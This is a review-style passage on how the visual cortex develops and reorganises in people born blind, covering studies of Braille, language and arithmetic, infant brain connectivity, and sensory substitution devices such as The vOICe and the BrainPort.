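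Korczyk, Rączy and Szwed (2026), in *Repetition Suppression for Mirror Images of Objects and Not Braille Letters*, tested this with mirror images. A mirrored toothbrush is still a toothbrush, but a mirrored "b" is a "d". Brain areas usually respond less to something they have just responded to, so a weaker response to the second of two images suggests that the area does not distinguish them. In sighted readers, the word area shows this drop when an object follows its mirror image, but not when a letter does.

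Korczyk and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 18 people born blind. In the first, a conveyor belt brought pairs of everyday objects to the participant's hand. Many areas, including parts of the ventral visual cortex, responded less to mirrored pairs, as in sighted people. In the second, a Braille display showed pairs of letters for 0.8 seconds. The left parietal cortex, which helps to process touch and space, and the left lateral occipital cortex, which helps to process shape, responded differently to a letter and its mirror image, but the researchers found no such difference in the word area. They could have missed an effect there, since they tested only 18 people and had trouble locating the word area in some of them. Still, the result counts against Reich and colleagues' conclusion that blind and sighted readers process words in the same way.

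The word area can also begin to respond to touch in people who have always been able to see. In *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* (2016), sighted adults took a course in reading Braille with their fingers. Touching Braille words reduced activity in their word area before the course but not afterwards.

### A map of the visual field in people without eyes

Brain areas are active even when a person is resting. Researchers call two areas functionally connected if their activity tends to rise and fall together. In sighted people, points in V1 and in the next visual areas, V2 and V3, are most closely connected if they serve the same part of the visual field.

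*Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found the same layout in people blind from early in life. For each point in V2 and V3, one study identified the patch of V1 whose activity best predicted the activity there. These patches formed a map of the visual field even in people born without eyes, so the general layout can develop without sight or signals from a retina. Its finer detail may depend on them, as it depends on retinal waves in mice, but fMRI would not detect that.

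Other connections do change in blind people. Activity matches less closely between the left and right visual cortex, and between the parts of V2 that serve the upper and lower visual field, while neighbouring stages such as V1 and V2 become more closely connected. Xiao and colleagues point out that the connections that survive mostly follow direct nerve fibres. The upper and lower parts of V2 have no direct link, so their activity may normally match because of what people see. This explanation works less well for the two hemispheres, because a bundle of fibres does connect them. The bundle is smaller than usual in people born blind, but one study that found fewer connections through it saw no reliable drop in matched activity between the areas they join.

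The surviving map is a layout of connections, and this evidence doesn't show that blind people use it to represent space. But it does complicate the argument about faces, because the part of the cortex that would have served the centre of gaze still has its usual place in the network, even though no images reach it. Its position could therefore help determine where the face area forms in blind people, even though looking at faces could not.

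### Why connections may predict an area's role

The metamodal, or task-specific, account is a proposed explanation for why so many areas keep their specialisation. According to Xiao and colleagues, it has two parts. The first is that an area's local circuits suit a particular kind of computation, whichever sense supplies the signals. For example, a circuit that compares activity at neighbouring positions from one moment to the next could detect movement across the retina, across the skin or from one side of the head to the other. The second is that each area has early connections to particular networks elsewhere in the brain, which make it more useful for some tasks than others.

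An area's connections may predict its role better than its sensory input does, because they determine which other areas can use its output. Ratan Murty and colleagues tested this by measuring how closely activity in and around the face area matched activity in the rest of the brain. They then trained a computer model to predict from these connections where the response to faces would be. A model trained on sighted people accurately predicted the location in blind people, and the reverse also worked. Sensory input could not have produced this shared pattern, because the sighted people had used their eyes and the blind people their hands. Connections to the frontal and parietal lobes seemed to matter most.

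The direction of cause is uncertain, because two areas that have processed faces together for thirty years may be active together for that reason. Anatomical connections are better evidence, and Xiao and colleagues describe a study that measured them near the place area. These connections predicted how strongly the cortex there preferred large man-made objects, and a model trained on either blind or sighted people again worked for the other group. But nerve fibres also change with experience, and both studies scanned adults.

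The idea that visual areas in people born blind perform their usual computation on new input works best for the higher visual areas. Xiao and colleagues report that the connections of these areas are similar in blind and sighted people, while those of V1 and its neighbours differ much more. These early areas also respond to language and arithmetic in people born blind, which is hard to explain as a visual computation on new input.

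An area that prefers the same category in blind and sighted people may still serve a different function in each group. In *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2025) argue that how visual properties guide behaviour matters more in these areas than which category a picture belongs to. A face area might help a sighted person recognise a friend across a street and a blind person identify a facial expression by touch.

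### Inherited structure or shared statistics

The other senses carry much of the same information as vision, so these findings don't establish that the specialised areas are innate, though people often take them as evidence that they are. It is plausible that connections present at birth guide the brain's development, as Nancy Kanwisher, the senior researcher on the touch study, told MIT News they may. She said the brain does not develop just by "doing statistics on the input".

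Some input statistics belong to the objects themselves, so they can reach the brain through several senses. A face has its eyes above its nose and its nose above its mouth whether it is seen or touched, and the position of a passing car changes smoothly for both the eye and the ear. A general learning rule could therefore find similar categories in sight and touch without inborn knowledge of them, much as Saxe and colleagues' algorithms learned from photographs, sounds and glove data.

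Some evidence suggests that shape matters even when sound conveys it. Bola and colleagues, in *Preference for animate domain sounds in the fusiform gyrus of blind individuals*, compared laughing, crying, yawning and sneezing with speech, animal sounds and the sounds of objects. They found that the fusiform gyrus's preference for living things depended on how well a sound corresponded to a particular shape and action. A laugh, for example, goes with a particular mouth shape, which a blind person knows from making it.

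Shared statistics can explain why a blind person's brain distinguishes faces from chairs, but not why it does so in the same few square centimetres as everyone else's. Some common starting layout must account for that, but it need not include anything about faces. The word area also forms in a consistent place, although nobody inherits an area for reading. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* mentions that adults who had spent much of their childhood looking at Pokémon had a distinct response to the characters in a consistent part of their visual cortex. In both cases, learning produced the specialisation, and something already present in the brain guided where it formed.

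Arcaro and Livingstone argue in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (2024) that the category areas come from a general-purpose architecture that organises itself around an individual's experience. Their strongest evidence is that monkeys raised without seeing faces lack face patches. This seems to conflict with the results from blind people. Both results would make sense if face areas need experience of faces through some sense, because the blind participants had touched faces and known people all their lives. But a monkey can presumably feel its own face, so this explanation works only if occasional touch is not enough.

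The preserved areas are therefore good evidence against the narrow idea that signals from the eye determine what visual cortex becomes. They are weaker evidence against the data-alone claim, whose defenders can count hearing and touch as data. The areas' consistent location and the map of the visual field in people without eyes are hardest for those defenders to explain, because no sense supplies either.

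Studying babies can help separate inheritance from learning. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* (2026) found that patterns of activity already distinguished categories at that age, and that simple visual features did not explain the result. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (2024) found a response to faces near the adult location even in the youngest babies tested. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) found that all three regions adults use for scenes responded preferentially to scenes within the first nine months. Babies who couldn't yet crawl also showed this preference, so it can't come from finding their own way around. Babies could still have learned these responses by looking, since a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours.

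Scans of blind babies before and after they begin to explore faces with their hands would be more informative, but researchers have studied few blind children of any age. Another experiment could keep the statistics the same and change the use, by teaching two groups of blind children the same raised shapes by touch, as letters for one group and as landmarks on a map for the other. The training would have to start young, because monkeys that learned to recognise written symbols developed a new specialised region only if they began early. The two groups should develop the response in the same place if the statistics of the shapes determine where the brain processes them, but in different places if connections to other networks determine it. In the second case, scans taken before the training might predict where each response would develop.

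## People born blind: visual cortex active in language, arithmetic and memory

In people born blind, some visual areas keep roughly their usual role, but others become active when these people follow a sentence, do a sum or recall a list of words. If visual cortex actually helps carry out these tasks, its role has changed more than that of A1 in the rewired ferrets, because A1 still processed signals from a sense organ.

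### Braille and magnetic pulses

Sadato and colleagues reported in 1996 that reading Braille activates V1 in blind people. A year later, Cohen and colleagues tested whether blind readers depend on this activity. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that briefly disturb the cortex beneath it. Pulses aimed at the back of the visual cortex doubled Braille reading errors compared with pulses fired into the air.

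In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer find this result suspicious because pulses over visual cortex disrupted reading more than pulses over the touch cortex for the reading hand did. They argue that even if visual cortex had begun to help with touch, it should not matter more than the touch cortex itself.

The visual cortex may help with the words rather than the Braille dots. In 2004 Amedi and colleagues used a task without Braille, in which participants heard or were given a noun, such as "apple", and had to supply a matching verb, such as "eat". As Tomasello, Wennekers and colleagues (2019) describe in *Visual cortex recruitment during language processing in blind individuals*, pulses to the visual cortex during this task caused blind people to make more errors of meaning, but not more errors of sound. Sighted people showed a similar change only when the pulses went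 to the left prefrontal cortex.

The pulses therefore did more than distract people. But Makin and Krakauer also object that the effects of repeated pulses spread to other brain areas. Activity in the visual and prefrontal cortex is more closely matched in blind people than in sighted people, so pulses at the back of the head might disturb blind people's prefrontal cortex more. That would produce the same errors that Amedi and colleagues found.

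Damage from a stroke doesn't spread in the same way. *Language processing in the occipital cortex of congenitally blind adults* (Bedny, Pascual-Leone and colleagues, 2011) cites a woman, blind from early in life, who lost the ability to read Braille after a stroke on both sides of the occipital cortex, the region at the back of the brain that contains V1. This is a single case, and a stroke can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged region. Together with the TMS results, the case makes it likely that blind people use some part of their visual cortex for language, but it doesn't show which part they use or what that part does.

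### Sentences that are easier than the control task

Language tasks are often harder than their control tasks, so extra activity during them might reflect effort or memory rather than language. Bedny and colleagues avoided this problem by making the control tasks harder. In their first experiment, ten blind and 22 sighted people answered questions about short stories or matched pieces of speech played backwards. They answered 82% of the story questions correctly, but 54% of the questions about backwards speech. In blind participants, the stories still produced more activity around V1 in the left hemisphere than the backwards speech did, and the difference was larger than in sighted participants.

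In the second experiment, 11 people born blind and 17 sighted people heard one of five kinds of sound and then a short probe, such as a single word. They had to say whether the probe had been part of the first sound.

| What participants heard | Grammatical structure | Real content words | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | yes | yes | 82% |
| Sentences with invented nouns, verbs and adjectives | yes | no | 80% |
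| Lists of real words | no | yes | 80% |
| Lists of invented words | no | no | 72% |
| Speech played backwards | no | no | 76% |

In blind participants, three areas of the left visual cortex responded more to sounds that had grammatical structure and to sounds that contained real words. The usual language areas of sighted people responded in the same way. Effort can't explain the stronger responses, because sentences were the easiest condition. A region on the right responded to sound, but its response did not differ between the five conditions. The analysis of each area on the left included only seven or eight people.

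In 2015, Lane and colleagues studied grammar using sentences in which a phrase stands far from its verb. In "the cat that the dog chased ran home", for example, the listener has to work out that "the cat" is the object of "chased". The visual cortex of people born blind responded more to these sentences than to simpler ones. Xiao and colleagues report that people with stronger responses in visual cortex also did better on tasks of this kind.

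*Enhanced performance on a sentence comprehension task in congenitally blind adults* compared 25 people born blind with 52 sighted people and found that the blind group understood sentences better. Using visual cortex for language might explain the difference, but so might a lifetime of following speech without seeing the speaker.

The visual cortex of blind people may also be involved in memory. In 2003 Amedi and colleagues found that blind people with more activity in V1 remembered words better, and some researchers have suggested that the visual cortex helps store long-term memories, as the hippocampus does. Bedny and colleagues think this unlikely, because the part of the brain that contains the hippocampus was not sensitive to language in their experiment. They suggest that the visual cortex instead helps encode and retrieve words, much as the prefrontal cortex does.

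### Larger numbers, larger responses

In *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking*, Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues (2016) tested arithmetic in 17 people born blind and 19 blindfolded sighted people. Participants heard two equations, such as 7 − 2 = x and 5 − 3 = x, and judged whether x was the same in both. In the control task, they judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. Some equations used two-digit numbers, such as 27 − 12 = x, and some required an extra step, such as x − 2 = 7.

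In blind participants, a region towards the back of the right hemisphere responded more to equations than to sentences, and more to two-digit numbers than to one-digit numbers. In sighted participants, the number of digits had no detectable effect there. The effect of the extra algebraic step did not reliably differ between the two groups. A neighbouring region of the blind participants' visual cortex responded more to sentences than to equations.

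The usual number area, in a fold of the parietal lobe, also responded more to harder equations in both blind and sighted people. In blind people, the visual region worked alongside this area rather than replacing it, but what the visual region contributed is unclear. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that the blind people who were best at the sums had more activity in their visual cortex, but that the blind group did no better overall than the sighted group. *Précis of Preservation and plasticity in the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, 2020) describes a separate test in which 24 people born blind solved 67% of subtraction problems and 15 sighted people solved 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

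### A cortex that could take many roles

Biologists call a stem cell pluripotent if it can develop into many types of cell. Marina Bedny, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, applied the idea to the brain in *Evidence from Blindness for a Cognitively Pluripotent Cortex* (2017). Bedny proposes that at birth, areas of the human cortex are "capable of assuming a broad range of unrelated cognitive functions". Signals from the eye normally dominate the developing visual cortex. Without them, signals from frontal and parietal networks dominate, and each part of the visual cortex develops a role in the network it is most closely connected to.

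Bedny and colleagues found that in people born blind, the language areas of visual cortex were less closely connected than usual to auditory cortex but more closely connected to frontal language areas. They suggest that language information reaches visual cortex from the frontal lobe rather than from the auditory pathway. The ferret surgery, by contrast, sent signals from a sense organ up through the thalamus.

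Kanjlia scanned 25 people born blind and 43 sighted people while they rested. In the blind group, activity in the part of visual cortex that responds to sums rose and fell mainly with activity in the prefrontal area for sums. The part that responds to sentences was similarly linked to the prefrontal area for language. Sighted people showed the same pattern, but weaker, although their visual cortex responded to neither sums nor sentences.

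On this hypothesis, what a learner becomes depends on the brain's connections as well as on sensory input, so it doesn't support the claim that input alone decides. A summary of Bedny's research grant on Grantome says that the function of cortex depends on its input, but adds that this input is "determined by experience and connectivity". Signals from the frontal lobe are input to a small piece of cortex, but the connections that carry them are part of the learner, whose own input is what reaches the ears, skin and other sense organs. The two neighbouring regions in Kanjlia's participants belonged to the same people, so sensory experience can't explain why one region took up arithmetic and the other sentences. Bedny's hypothesis attributes the difference to the regions' connections.

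Tomasello and colleagues built a computer model that shows how the visual cortex of blind people could become active in language. The model simulated 12 brain areas, with connections based on human anatomy, and strengthened links between cells that were active together. They trained 13 "sighted" copies on words for objects and actions, along with matching signals in the visual or motor areas. Another 13 "blind" copies received no visual input. In the blind copies, the groups of cells that represented action words spread into the primary visual cortex (V1). In the sighted copies, unrelated visual signals arrived while the model was learning these words, which kept V1 out of the groups.

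This influence test shows that a simple learning rule could lead visual cortex to respond to language if the necessary connections exist. It doesn't explain where those connections come from, because the designers supplied them.

### Stronger old signals or a new computation?

Makin and Krakauer accept that the visual cortex of blind people is active in language, arithmetic and memory tasks, but they argue that blindness may be unmasking weak inputs that everyone has. They do not think the cortex has reorganised in their strict sense, which requires a new computation.

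Suppose hard sums raise activity in a sighted person's visual cortex by 0.02% more than easy sums do, too little for a scanner to detect. If blindness made the input that causes this difference ten times as strong, the difference would be 0.2%, and researchers might mistake it for a new response to arithmetic.

Some of Kanjlia's results make such weak inputs plausible. In one experiment, 16 people born blind and 18 sighted people heard sequences of 4, 8, 16 or 32 beeps. In both groups, a classifier could distinguish the numbers using activity in the visual region that responds to sums in blind people. The classifier was more accurate for numbers that differed by a larger ratio, such as 4 and 32, only in blind people, a pattern typical of the brain's approximate sense of number. Sighted people's visual cortex therefore carries some information about how many beeps they heard, though perhaps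 in a different form from blind people's.

Xiao and colleagues reply that unmasking does not seem enough to explain responses that depend on the task or grow with its difficulty. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that blindness just makes visual cortex more active in general. It is weaker against the idea that blindness amplifies a particular signal from the frontal lobe, because that signal might already vary with difficulty. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that anyone has proved that a new computation exists. They keep the word "reorganisation", but only to describe changes in when visual areas are active and which other areas they work with.

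Makin and Krakauer's complaint about the tasks is harder to answer. Complex tasks differ in many ways at once, including how much effort they take. In a study that Xiao and colleagues describe, blind people did easy and hard versions of several tasks. The hard versions raised activity across much of the visual cortex, and the places where it rose most in one task tended to show an increase in the others. These places were also closely connected to a network of frontal and parietal areas that responds to almost any demanding task. The visual region in Kanjlia's study might therefore have been responding to the effort of handling larger numbers rather than to arithmetic itself.

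General effort doesn't explain all the results. Bedny and colleagues found the strongest responses to sentences, the easiest condition, and Kanjlia found neighbouring regions with opposite preferences. According to Xiao and colleagues, comparisons between tasks often mix content with difficulty, while comparisons between easy and hard versions of the same task can't show whether a region also distinguishes between kinds of content. Both explanations could be right if visual cortex in blind people has some areas that respond to effort in general and others that are more specialised.

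Makin and Krakauer also argue that most of these effects occur in higher visual areas, which may never have been purely visual, and that the evidence for them in V1 is poor. There is good evidence that V1 is at least active. *Reduced lateralization of the language network in the blind* found that speech and reading activated V1 more in blind people than in sighted people. Van Ackeren, Barbero and colleagues (2018), in *Neuronal populations in the occipital cortex of the blind*, found that V1 activity in people blind from early life synchronized more closely with speech when the speech was intelligible. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found only weak traces of fine differences in word meaning in early visual areas, and leaves open whether people use these areas to understand meaning.

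A stroke in the left frontal cortex could provide a better test. If visual cortex helps process language in people born blind, rather than only echoing signals from frontal language areas, they should keep more language after such a stroke than sighted people would. Rebecca Saxe, who worked with Bedny on the language studies, made this prediction in an interview for *The Plastic Brain* (Trafton, 2015) and said that nobody had tested it.

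### Losing sight at different ages

The visual areas of blind children already respond to sound, especially speech, by early childhood, according to a study by Bedny and colleagues reported in Imaging Technology News (2015).

The effect depends on when a person loses sight. Kanjlia compared 20 people born blind with 13 who had become totally blind after the age of 17. In those who lost their sight later, visual cortex did not show the responses to sums and sentences found in people born blind, and its activity did not vary with the difficulty of the sums. Yet its connections with the frontal areas for sums and language were stronger than in sighted people. Kanjlia concludes that stronger connections are not enough to produce these responses, and that visual cortex has to interact with these networks early in development. The connections may also have been carrying different signals in the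 two groups.

The age at which this flexibility ends is uncertain. In *A sensitive period for language in the visual cortex*, Bedny and colleagues found that the visual cortex changes differently in people born blind and in people who lost their sight at nine or later. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* describes three professional mathematicians, one blind from birth and two from childhood. All three used the usual brain areas for mathematics, with extra activity in the visual cortex even in the two who could once see. The researchers suggest that this activity could reflect mental imagery, which is harder to rule out in people who remember seeing.

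The visual cortex also seems able to take on some functions later in life than others. According to Xiao and colleagues, the fusiform cortex can become involved in recognising voices even when people lose their sight later in life. For language and arithmetic, they report "stronger or more differentiated" responses in people born blind than in people who became blind as adults, which does not rule out weak responses in the second group.

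### Newborns resemble blind adults

Researchers had mostly studied adults, so they could not tell whether blindness adds connections between visual and frontal cortex or vision removes them. *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* (Tian, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults with 475 sighted babies, who were on average less than three weeks old.

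In sighted adults, activity in the higher visual areas matched activity in the areas for hearing, touch and movement more closely than activity in the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, the reverse was true, and the babies resembled the blind adults. The babies' overall pattern of connections correlated at 0.72 with that of blind adults and at 0.52 with that of sighted adults. In V1, the babies fell between the two adult groups.

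Vision is a likely cause of the change in sighted people's connections as they grow up. Babies differ from sighted adults in much more than visual experience, but blind adults have also grown up, and their higher visual areas still have the balance of connections found in babies. The change must take more than a few weeks, since this balance did not differ between babies with more visual experience and those with less. Tian and colleagues leave open whether vision shapes the connections, for example by making visual and motor areas active together, or only allows them to mature.

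This result supports part of Makin and Krakauer's case, because the links with the frontal lobe that seem unusual in blind adults are already strong in sighted newborns. Other features seem to develop because of blindness. In blind adults, the visual cortex on each side of the brain is linked much more closely to the prefrontal cortex on the same side than to that on the opposite side. This preference is much weaker in babies and sighted adults.

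The babies' results also fit poorly with the idea that connections present at birth determine which part of visual cortex takes up which task. Babies lacked the close pairing of visual and frontal areas for language. All their visual areas were more closely linked to the frontal areas for sums and self-control than to those for language. One hint of later specialisation was that the link with the frontal area for sums was strongest in the visual areas that respond to sums in blind adults. Tian and colleagues urge caution because they located these areas using adult brains, and the equivalent areas in a baby might be in slightly different places.

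### Different lives without sight

Xiao and colleagues describe a study in which the connections of V1 varied more among people born blind than among sighted people, especially the connections that differed most between the two groups on average. In another study, these individual patterns remained stable over about two years. Vision may therefore normally make people's brains more alike.

In blind people, V1's connection with the left frontal cortex was related to years of education. Schooling might have changed the connection, or people with a particular pattern of connections might have stayed in school longer. Either way, brains without vision don't all develop in the same way. We can't tell from this how much of the difference comes from the brains themselves, because blind people also differ in what they hear, touch and learn.

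Park and Fine (2024), in *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, put more emphasis on what people learn to do. A sighted baby may recognise its father by his face, and a blind baby by his footsteps. Park and Fine argue that the brain adapts to these demands as it does to reading or playing the flute, by reusing circuits whose original function suits the new skill. The lack of visual input may help by keeping the visual cortex immature for longer. They also say that the age limit for these changes resembles the one for learning complex skills, which extends well into adolescence, rather than the one for visual development, which they put at under five years.

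Park and Fine's best evidence that the demands of a skill affect where the brain handles it comes from sighted people who read two languages. In people who read English and French, the same areas respond to both languages, but in people who read English and Chinese, Chinese characters have separate patches in regions that also respond strongly to faces. Park and Fine suggest this is because readers must recognise both faces and Chinese characters from their overall arrangement.

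It is less clear which original function would suit V1 to language or arithmetic. Park and Fine point out that besides detecting edges, V1 carries information about the timing of rewards, whether a stimulus is familiar, and the order of events. A circuit that learns sequences might be useful for following a sentence, but so many tasks involve sequences that this explanation could fit almost any result. To test it, researchers would have to predict which skills V1 could not learn.

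## Late input: sensory substitution devices and restored sight

Some people first receive visual information after years of blindness, when their brains have already developed without it. A sensory substitution device delivers the information of one sense, usually sight, through another, such as touch or hearing. Surgeons can also give sight to people born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. If the result of either method differs from ordinary vision, what a brain learns may depend on when and how the information arrives, as well as on the information itself.

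### Pictures on the skin

In the 1960s Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that let blind people feel the picture from a television camera. The user sat in a dental chair and leaned against a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrators. Each vibrator switched on when its part of the picture was bright, so a white cup on a dark table produced a cup-shaped patch of vibration on the user's back. The user aimed the camera and worked its zoom lens by hand.

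*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes tests of the chair with 30 blind people and more than 50 sighted people. Seven people born blind each practiced for over 40 hours with about 25 objects, such as a coffee cup, a telephone and a stuffed animal. At first they often took up to 15 minutes to identify a new object, but by the fifth attempt they often needed only ten seconds. They could also describe how several objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. The camera pointed down at the table from a shallow angle, so farther objects appeared higher in the picture. Some users ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image.

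People identified shapes much more accurately and quickly when they could move the camera. With a fixed camera and no feedback, they were still close to guessing after 60 trials of telling a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With feedback on their mistakes, they reached 60% correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds to answer. When they could also sweep the camera across the shapes, they got every answer right in the third block of 18 trials and took a second or less.

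Moving the camera also changed what people felt. They described sensations on their backs when the camera was still, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Bach-y-Rita and colleagues had found the same thing in a 1969 report, excerpted in Active Archives' *A vision substitution system*. White and colleagues suggest that sensations seem to come from a stable outside world when they change as the person moves the sensor. However, experienced blind users could judge the direction of stripes quickly and accurately even with the camera still.

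The same picture could therefore lead to different experiences, depending on whether the user controlled the camera. Input could still determine the outcome if signals from the user's own hands count as input, but then the input depends partly on what the learner does, as it does for a young monkey that chooses to look at faces.

Blind and sighted people learned to use the chair about equally well. White and colleagues point out that this result was not certain in advance. One theory of the time held that early vision has to build the brain's circuits for recognising shapes, and so predicted that people born blind would learn slowly, although they had handled shapes all their lives.

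Later devices use the tongue instead of the back. The display in *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* was a three-centimetre square with 144 electrical contacts. *Successful tactile based visual sensory substitution use functions independently* describes the BrainPort, a commercial version with 400 contacts and a camera on a pair of glasses. More contacts may not help much on every part of the tongue, since *Poor resolution at the back of the tongue is the bottleneck* found that the tongue itself limits how well people recognise patterns.

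### A rising line in sound

*An Experimental System for Auditory Image Representations* (Meijer, 1992) described a device that turns pictures into sound. It is now called The vOICe, and its capital letters stand for "Oh I see". The first version divided a picture into 64 rows and 64 columns. The device plays the columns one after another, from left to right. Each pixel produces a tone, which is higher in pitch for higher pixels and louder for brighter ones. All the tones in a column sound together, like a chord.

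Suppose the picture is a thin white line on a black background, rising from the bottom left corner to the top right. Each column contains one bright pixel, one row higher than in the column before, so the listener hears one tone at a time. The tones run from 500 Hz for the bottom row to 5,000 Hz for the top row. If the rows are equal musical steps apart, the frequency for row r, counting from the bottom, is:

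500 × 10^((r − 1)/63) Hz

The whole picture takes 1.05 seconds, or about 0.016 seconds per column. The tone starts at 500 Hz, reaches 1,077 Hz a third of the way across (column 22) and 2,321 Hz two thirds of the way across (column 43), and ends at 5,000 Hz. Each step is smaller than a semitone, so the listener hears a fairly smooth rise of just over three octaves. A *New Scientist* article on the website of the device, The vOICe, spells this sound "ooiieep". A falling line sounds like "eeiioop", and a rising line that is twice as steep covers the same three octaves in half the time.

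According to The vOICe's *Mini-Tutorial*, a horizontal line produces one long, steady tone, and a vertical line produces a short burst of noise. The lines are the same shape at different angles, but they sound almost nothing alike. The device keeps much of the information in the picture but changes its input statistics, because it plays neighbouring points in a column together at different pitches and neighbouring points in a row one after another. If users learn something different from people with ordinary sight, these altered statistics could therefore be the cause, rather than the users' age or brains.

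People can use Meijer's rules for converting pictures into sound without much practice. Kim and Zatorre (2008) gave some sighted people a short training session with Meijer's system and told others only the rules. Both groups did better than chance, with no detectable difference between them. The particular rules may not matter much. Meijer chose them mainly for technical reasons, and *Learning visual-to-auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility in image-to-sound mapping* reports that learners are flexible about which rules a device uses.

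### What people can do after training

*'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* (Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi, 2012) measured how much detail trained users of The vOICe can make out. Eight of the nine participants were blind from birth and the other from early in life. Each had 32.5 to 101 hours of individual training (73 on average), usually in one two-hour session a week. They learned from hundreds of still pictures of shapes, letters, everyday objects, faces and houses and also practised with a camera mounted on glasses.

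The test used a letter E that could point in any of four directions, as in an eye clinic. Each participant had 16 attempts at each size and passed that size if more than 60% of the answers were correct. Someone guessing at random would pass a given size less than twice in a thousand tests.

The participants' acuity ranged from 20/200 to 20/600, and five of the nine did better than 20/400, the World Health Organization's threshold for blindness. A person with 20/400 vision has to stand 20 feet from a letter that someone with normal sight can read from 400 feet. At one metre, the best participant could tell the direction of an E about 15 mm tall, while the weakest needed one of 44 mm. People using a tongue display with 144 contacts had reached 20/860, and the best retinal implant then in development had reached 20/1000.

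These scores do not measure speed. Participants listened to each letter for as long as they liked and took nine seconds on average to answer, while a sighted person can tell at a glance which way an E points. During training, participants also copied the posture of a person standing a few metres away and walked along crowded corridors without hitting obstacles, and one learned to recognise facial expressions. Striem-Amit and colleagues observed these abilities but did not measure them in controlled tests.

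*How well do you see what you hear?* objects that a test of trained blind people cannot separate the device's resolution from the effects of practice or of changes in their brains. Striem-Amit and colleagues expected sighted people to reach similar scores with training, but had not tested this. Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi (2014), in *Color improves “visual” acuity via sound*, tested 13 blind and 10 blindfolded sighted people with the EyeMusic, a different device that also conveys colour. Acuity was 20/800 when the E was all white and 20/400 when its long stroke was red. The colour may have helped people tell the parts of the letter apart, rather than giving them finer detail.

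### Visual cortex after training

For *Cross-modal plasticity revealed by electrotactile stimulation of the tongue* (2005), researchers trained blindfolded sighted people and people born blind to tell patterns apart with a tongue display. After training, the display activated the occipital cortex only in the blind group, where this activity rose and fell with activity in the left parietal cortex. Signals from the tongue may therefore reach the visual cortex through the parietal lobe.

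Some visual areas respond to touch in sighted people too. *Crossmodal Recruitment of the Ventral Visual Stream in Congenital Blindness* describes eight blind and ten sighted people who learned to recognise shapes with their tongues. The two groups learned at the same rate. An area at the side of the occipital lobe that responds to object shape became active in both groups, while other parts of the ventral visual cortex became active only in the blind group.

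Studies conflict on whether movement felt by touch activates the motion region hMT+ in sighted people. Ptito, Matteau and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge the direction of moving dots by touch. Both groups did equally well, but only the blind group showed more activity in the middle temporal area, which is part of hMT+. Matteau, Kupers and colleagues (2010) found in *Beyond visual, aural and haptic movement perception* that motion on the tongue activated hMT+ in both groups. Because the two teams overlapped, the conflict may come from a difference in methods. The first study used positron emission tomography, which tracks a radioactive substance through the brain and can miss weak responses.

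Amir Amedi and colleagues ran a more informative test with The vOICe in 2007. Some participants had learned to work out an object's shape from its sound, while others had only memorised which sound went with which object. The brain area that processes object shape became active in the first group, in both blind and sighted people, but not in the second. This is a small test of whether input is sufficient, because both groups heard the same kind of sounds and differed only in what they had learned to do with them. The sounds alone did not determine whether the area became active. The result does support the metamodal account, on which an area keeps its usual task whichever sense supplies the signals.

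Visual cortex can also begin to respond to touch within days. *We can use our visual cortex for touch* (Bownds, 2008) quotes the summary of an experiment in which sighted adults wore blindfolds for five days while practising touch tasks. By the fifth day, touch activated their occipital cortex, and magnetic pulses to that area made them worse at recognising Braille characters. A day after they took off the blindfolds, the pulses no longer had this effect.

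New long-range fibres could hardly grow and disappear so quickly. The experimenters conclude that vision normally masks connections that everyone has, much as Makin and Krakauer argue in *Against cortical reorganisation*. The experimenters also suggest that these quick changes could lead to slower, more permanent ones if people went without sight for longer. This might explain why the blind participants in the tongue studies showed more activity than the sighted participants, who presumably wore blindfolds only during the sessions.

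### Seeing, touching or reading

Bach-y-Rita thought that people who use these devices see. In *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*, he wrote that "we see with our brain, not our eyes", because the eye sends the brain only nerve pulses, not an image. If the same information arrives as pulses from the skin, the brain should be able to see with those. He pointed out that blind users could catch a ball rolling across a table.

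In *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision*, Peli (2020) argues that such successes don't show that users see. Eye tests measure the limits of a visual system that already works, and people can often pass them in other ways. In one study, ten colour-blind people practised a colour-sorting test at home for an average of 70 minutes. Five then got a perfect score, although they were as colour-blind as before. Several said they had used brightness.

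Peli makes a similar criticism of a trial of the BrainPort. Blind users practised recognising ten words, but most failed to name the required six. Passing would have proved little, because the words differed in length and in the positions of their tall and hanging letters. To show this, Peli and colleagues trained sighted people on pictures that kept only these features of the words. After 150 trials, the participants named the right word 97.5% of the time. When the researchers mixed the ten words with 50 new ones, participants named 82% of the trained words but only 24% of the new ones.

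For Peli, vision goes beyond detecting patterns to include recovering a three-dimensional scene from a flat image, recognising things from new angles and perceiving a stable world while moving through it. Peli says that nobody knows whether substitution devices provide these abilities. White and colleagues report some relevant observations. Users of the chair described objects that partly hid one another, and some perceived depth when two rods turned in front of the camera. But White and colleagues give no success rates, and Peli's demand for tests that people can't pass by other means applies to these observations too.

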